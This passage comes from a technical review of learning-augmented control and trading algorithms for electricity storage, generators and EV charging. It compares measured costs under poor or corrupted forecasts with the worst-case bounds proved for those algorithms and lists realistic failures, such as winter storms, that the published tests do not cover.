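Lee and colleagues varied the trust parameter λ from 0 to 1, where a smaller value means more trust. With accurate advice, the rule reached the optimum when λ was 0.1 or less. With very poor advice, those same values led to higher costs than using no advice. When λ was 0.4 or more, the rule did better than the one without advice, even when the advice was poor.

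The advised rule at λ = 0.4 did better on average than the rule without advice, but its worst-case guarantee is weaker. In these tests β, the ratio of the lowest grid price to the generator's cost, was about 0.15, so the advised rule has a proved limit of 1 + 0.85/0.4 ≈ 3.1 times the optimum, compared with 1.85 times for the rule without advice.

Operators don't know the best λ in advance, so Lee and colleagues also tried using the value that would have been best in the previous billing period. When they varied the peak price, this came very close to the best choice in hindsight. It could fail badly after a sudden change in conditions, though. A month of accurate forecasts leads the site to choose a small λ, and so to trust the forecast more, in the next month. At λ = 0.1, the proved limit on cost is 9.5 times the optimum.

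Another version updated the forecast of the break-even point as actual prices and demand came in. It did slightly better in the worst cases and about the same on average.

### Deliberately corrupted forecasts

Bibbens and colleagues also corrupted the advice by mixing the best possible buying schedule with the most expensive one in varying proportions. The cost of following the advice blindly and the cost of blending it equally with PAWS both rose in proportion to the share of bad advice. PAWS-DA's cost rose more slowly at every trust setting. PAWS and the even-buying strategy ignore advice, so the corruption didn't affect them.

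Li tested Learning-Augmented Control on problems outside energy. In one, a robot had to follow a looping path for 200 steps, using forecasts five steps ahead. The forecasts were perfect in the first and last thirds of the run, but in the middle third, large errors affected two of every five steps.

Plain MPC became unstable during the attack. Li's controller performed nearly as well as one that ignores forecasts, and had the lowest total cost over the whole run. In a separate test, Li gradually increased the size of the errors and averaged five runs at each level. Plain MPC's cost rose quickly, while the protected controller's stayed low.

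Li's other system was a simplified robot arm with nonlinear motion and a limit on its position. Under a similar attack, Learning-Augmented Control had smaller cost spikes and steadier trust than the earlier self-tuning method. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because self-tuning had to use a linear approximation of the arm.

A robot's position and a battery's charge follow similar mathematics, so these tests are relevant to storage. But the attack differs from a weather emergency, because its large errors came and went every few steps and the forecasts recovered completely afterwards. If each step were an hour, the whole run would last about eight days and the attack nearly three. Li's controller also learned of errors much sooner with five-step forecasts than it would with day-ahead ones.

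### Electric-vehicle charging before and after the pandemic

*Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (2022) tests vehicle charging under a real and lasting change in driver behaviour. A reinforcement-learning policy learned to manage charging from four months of pre-pandemic data from a real garage. Its performance deteriorated badly after stay-at-home orders sharply reduced the number of drivers. The paper's remedy is to combine the policy with advice from a model of the system.

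The number of charging sessions and the energy delivered had begun to recover by January 2021, but drivers' arrival times were still more spread out than before. An operator watching only total energy might have concluded that the old policy was safe to use again.

*Out-of-Distribution-Aware Electric Vehicle Charging* (2023) tested a protected policy on the same kind of shift over 1,200 training episodes. The conditions changed from pre-pandemic charging and sunny weather to charging data from 1 July 2021 and rainy weather. The protected policy's rewards varied less than those of ordinary reinforcement learning. They were high on average before the shift and recovered promptly after it.

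The policy kept training during the shift, so this test measures how well it recovers once it has data from the new conditions. A garage operator would also want to know how it performs on the first unfamiliar day. Average reward can hide that day's performance, as well as any cars that leave without enough charge.

### Measured losses and proved limits

The table compares some of these results with the theorems. The battery result comes from Umenberger and Rasmussen's small test of their algorithm for limiting battery wear.

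| Test | Measured result | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| RobustML at ε = δ = 1, heavy noise | close to greedy control's cost, or below it | 3 times greedy control's cost, plus 3D |
| Generator rule without advice | over 1.6 times the optimum at most locations | about 1.85 times the optimum |
| PAWS-DA, middle trust setting | roughly 1.2 times the optimum | 4.7 times the cost of following the advice |
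| Battery-wear algorithm without advice | revenue 1.6% below the optimum | optimum up to about 11 times the revenue |

Only the generator rule came close to its limit. For the others, the limit is a poor guide to the likely bill. In the peak-aware trading tests, the ratio of the highest price to the lowest possible total cost, κ, is 192. With this κ, the published robustness limit for PAWS-DA at the high-trust setting is about 398 times the optimum. But a buyer who acquired everything in one interval at the highest assumed price would pay at most 288 times the optimum. The guarantee at that setting therefore does not exclude any possible outcome, even though the algorithm performed well.

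At the middle setting, the published limit is about 206, and a sharper formula in the same proof gives about 131. PAWS, which ignores advice, has a limit of about 28. An operator who wants a useful worst-case limit here must therefore give up most of the benefit of good advice.

The battery-wear test used 2,000 rounds of prices drawn independently from one distribution. The algorithm earned 171.08, compared with 173.90 for the optimum. An existing method that estimates the cost of wear from past revenue earned 140.19, because it set that cost too low and wore the battery out early. The limit of about 11 assumes worst-case prices, which are much harder to handle than the random prices in this test. The limit also assumes that the battery uses at most one unit of its life per round, plus ordinary ageing.

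This was a single synthetic run of the algorithm without advice. Umenberger and Rasmussen leave tests with real prices and realistic battery ageing to future work.

The bound in Li's theorem is even further from the measured results. In the earlier example of a battery kept half full, the bound is 89 times the optimal cost for a full year but roughly 500 times for a 200-step run like those in Li's tests, because the controller has less time to spread out the cost of learning.

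### Realistic failures missing from the tests

In the RobustML tests, the noise was equally strong throughout each run. A deployed policy is more likely to perform well for months and then fail. RobustML would respond more slowly to such a failure because it compares total costs since the start.

Suppose greedy control costs $100 a day and the policy costs $88, a saving within the measured range. After 100 days, the policy is $1,200 ahead. A storm then raises the policy's cost to $300 a day, while greedy control still costs $100. With ε and δ at 1, RobustML takes about six days to switch, because the policy first has to use up its lead. With both at 0.7, it takes about 35 days, and both delays are longer than Winter Storm Elliott lasted.

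An operator could restart the totals every day. RobustML could then switch much sooner, but the guarantee's added constant (3D when ε is 1) would apply every day instead of once. The published tests don't measure this trade-off.

The tests of buyers also assume that the grid can always deliver power, which it couldn't during Winter Storms Uri and Elliott. A protected buyer might follow its rule in such a storm and still receive no power.

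Another missing case is a baseline that fails together with the policy, since greedy control in the plant test knew the current demand exactly.

A test on real data can still reveal little about how an algorithm performs in a storm. The Texas prices in the trading test cover February 2021, when Winter Storm Uri struck, but four storm days in five years would supply only about two of the 1,000 randomly chosen days. Even very poor results on those days would have little effect on an average.

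Researchers could test several of these cases by replaying a past emergency. They would need the forecasts the operator had at the time, the demand that followed (partly estimated if there were blackouts), and a record of which plants failed.
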